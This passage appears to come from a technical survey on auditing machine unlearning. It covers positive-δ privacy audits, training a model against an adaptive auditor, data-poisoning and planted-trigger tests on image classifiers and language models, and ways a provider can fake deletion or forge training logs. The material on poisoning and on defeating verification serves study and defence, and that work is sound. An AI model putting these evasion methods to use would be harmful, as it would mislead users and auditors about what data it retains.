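The main audit assumes that δ is zero, but the certificates for model clipping and rewind-to-delete use a positive δ, so a high bound would not strictly refute them. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive a version for positive δ, but it adds δ once for every possible list of guesses. With 4,500 batches, there are about e^4475 lists, so the test becomes useless even at δ = 10^(−10).

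This restriction seems avoidable. The retrained model is the same for every selection, so an attacker who sees only that model can do no better than guess at random. If random guesses reach a certain score with probability q, the certificate limits the probability of reaching it from an unlearned model to e^ε · q + δ. A δ of 0.00001 hardly changes this limit. No division by two is needed, because each unlearned model is compared directly with the retrained one. With thousands of batches, the resulting bounds would be roughly twice the published ones.

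Even an improved audit would take far more computing time than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The six-batch test uses 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 selections and then 100 evaluation runs, for a total of 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning for one setting. Each round takes 45 minutes or more. A provider can therefore run the test once to check an algorithm, but not after every deletion.

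### Training a model to defeat an attacker

If an attack can measure unlearning, a provider can also try to train the model until the attack fails. Di and colleagues do this in the game between an unlearner and an auditor described in the first section. The unlearner calculates how the auditor's best classifier would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. It does this with implicit differentiation, which finds how the solution of an optimisation problem shifts when its inputs shift. The unlearner can then use ordinary gradient steps to choose new parameters that make the auditor's task harder.

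This is stronger than training against one fixed attack, because the auditor adapts. But the auditor can choose only among classifiers that use certain features of the model's output. Suppose the auditor looks only at the probability of the correct label. The unlearner can give deleted images the same range of probabilities as unused ones, for example about 60%, but put the remaining 40% on a single wrong label. For unused images, the model spreads the 40% over several labels. The auditor can then only guess which images were deleted, but an attacker who looks at all the probabilities can recognise every one.

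A certificate covers every possible attack, whereas defeating the best attacker of one kind limits only how well that kind of attack can do, and only on the records used in the game. Testing the model with the same kind of attack is also circular, because the unlearning method has optimised the model to pass. A fair test would use attacks that the method did not use during unlearning, including per-record attacks.

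### Planted records

Auditors can also plant records whose effect they know how to detect. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) used harmful records this way and found that practical approximate methods did not remove the harm from image classifiers or language models, even with a generous computing budget.

One of their tests plants random noise instead of a harmful pattern. The auditor adds different noise to each of several training images and keeps a copy of it. After unlearning, they compute the gradient of the model's loss at each original image and measure how closely it aligns with that image's noise. A retrained model has never seen the noise, so the alignment should be zero on average. If the auditor scales each measurement to have a standard deviation of 1 and uses 1,000 images, the average for a retrained model will lie within 0.06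 of zero 95% of the time. An average of 0.3 would be strong evidence that the model still contains traces of the noise. The auditor doesn't need any stand-in models, because they chose the noise and know its distribution.

A planted record can show that unlearning failed only if the provider was asked to unlearn it. In practice, an attacker who poisons a dataset does not say which records they altered. *Delta-Influence* (2024) credits Pawelczyk and colleagues with drawing attention to this problem. If the harm survives because the provider missed some of the altered records, as in Schoepf's experiments, the attack shows only that detection failed.

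Schoepf's repair method adapts SSD to handle incomplete lists of harmful records. It reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. Successful repair is not evidence of private deletion, because a model can stop responding to a trigger and still reveal that a harmful record was in its training data.

### A provider that pretends to delete

All these tests assume that the provider cooperates. A provider that wants to save money or keep a valuable model might claim to have deleted a record without doing so. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a provider that controls the whole training process and can alter its logs or adjust the final model to pass a check. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues offers little protection against such a provider, which could run the algorithm it claims to use for the auditor and a different one for its customers.

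A person can try to check whether a provider has unlearned their images by planting a private trigger. Before contributing the images, they add a small pattern to some of them and give those a chosen label. If the model responds to the pattern before the deletion but not afterwards, this suggests that the provider removed the images. But a provider that knows which images the person wants deleted can train the model to ignore the pattern while keeping everything else it learned from them. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) therefore assumes that the provider knows who sent each request and will look for an easier way to pass the check than actual unlearning, such as a little extra training.

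Even an honest provider can disturb the signal that a verifier looks for, by training the model further after unlearning or removing some of its parameters to make it faster. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) proposes that a trusted third party with access to the model carry out the check, and aims for a test that still works after such changes.

Another approach is to inspect the provider's training log. The provider records which batch of data it used at each step and saves the parameters along the way, and the verifier repeats some of the steps to see whether the results match. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that a provider can forge such a log. Suppose a model is a single number θ, and the loss on each record is half its squared distance from θ. The average gradient for a batch containing 3 and 7 is θ − 5. A batch containing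 4 and 6 gives the same gradient, so it leads to the same value of θ. A provider that trained on the 7 can therefore replace the first batch with the second in its log and claim never to have used the 7, and every step will still pass the check.

In a neural network, two different batches rarely give exactly the same gradient. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies, and the forger only needs to find a batch whose gradient is close enough. The final parameters therefore can't prove whether the provider used a particular record, because training with or without it can produce the same parameters. The paper concludes that researchers need to reconsider how they define unlearning, for instance by restricting the training process so that forged batches are harder to find.

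In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) divide existing verification strategies into two types and give a procedure for defeating each. A provider using these procedures can pass verification while its model retains information from the records the provider claims to have deleted.

Some researchers have proposed that providers supply a proof of execution, which shows that a particular program ran on particular data. The provider first publishes a commitment to its training set, a short code that fixes the set's contents without revealing them. After a deletion, it publishes a new commitment and a cryptographic proof that the new model came from running the agreed unlearning program on the updated set. It also gives the person who requested the deletion a proof that their record is not in the new set. Alternatively, the provider can run the program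 inside a processor with a protected area that signs its results. This takes less computation but requires trust in the processor's manufacturer.

Such a proof would stop a provider from skipping the computation, but it covers only the data in the commitment. A provider could keep a copy of a deleted photograph with one pixel changed, and the proof that the original is absent would still be valid. It could also keep the old model and use it elsewhere. If the provider may choose its own batches, it could forge a sequence of batches and still produce a valid proof, because it can run the training program on them. The agreed program therefore has to determine the order of the records, for example from a random number that the provider receives only after it has committed to the data.
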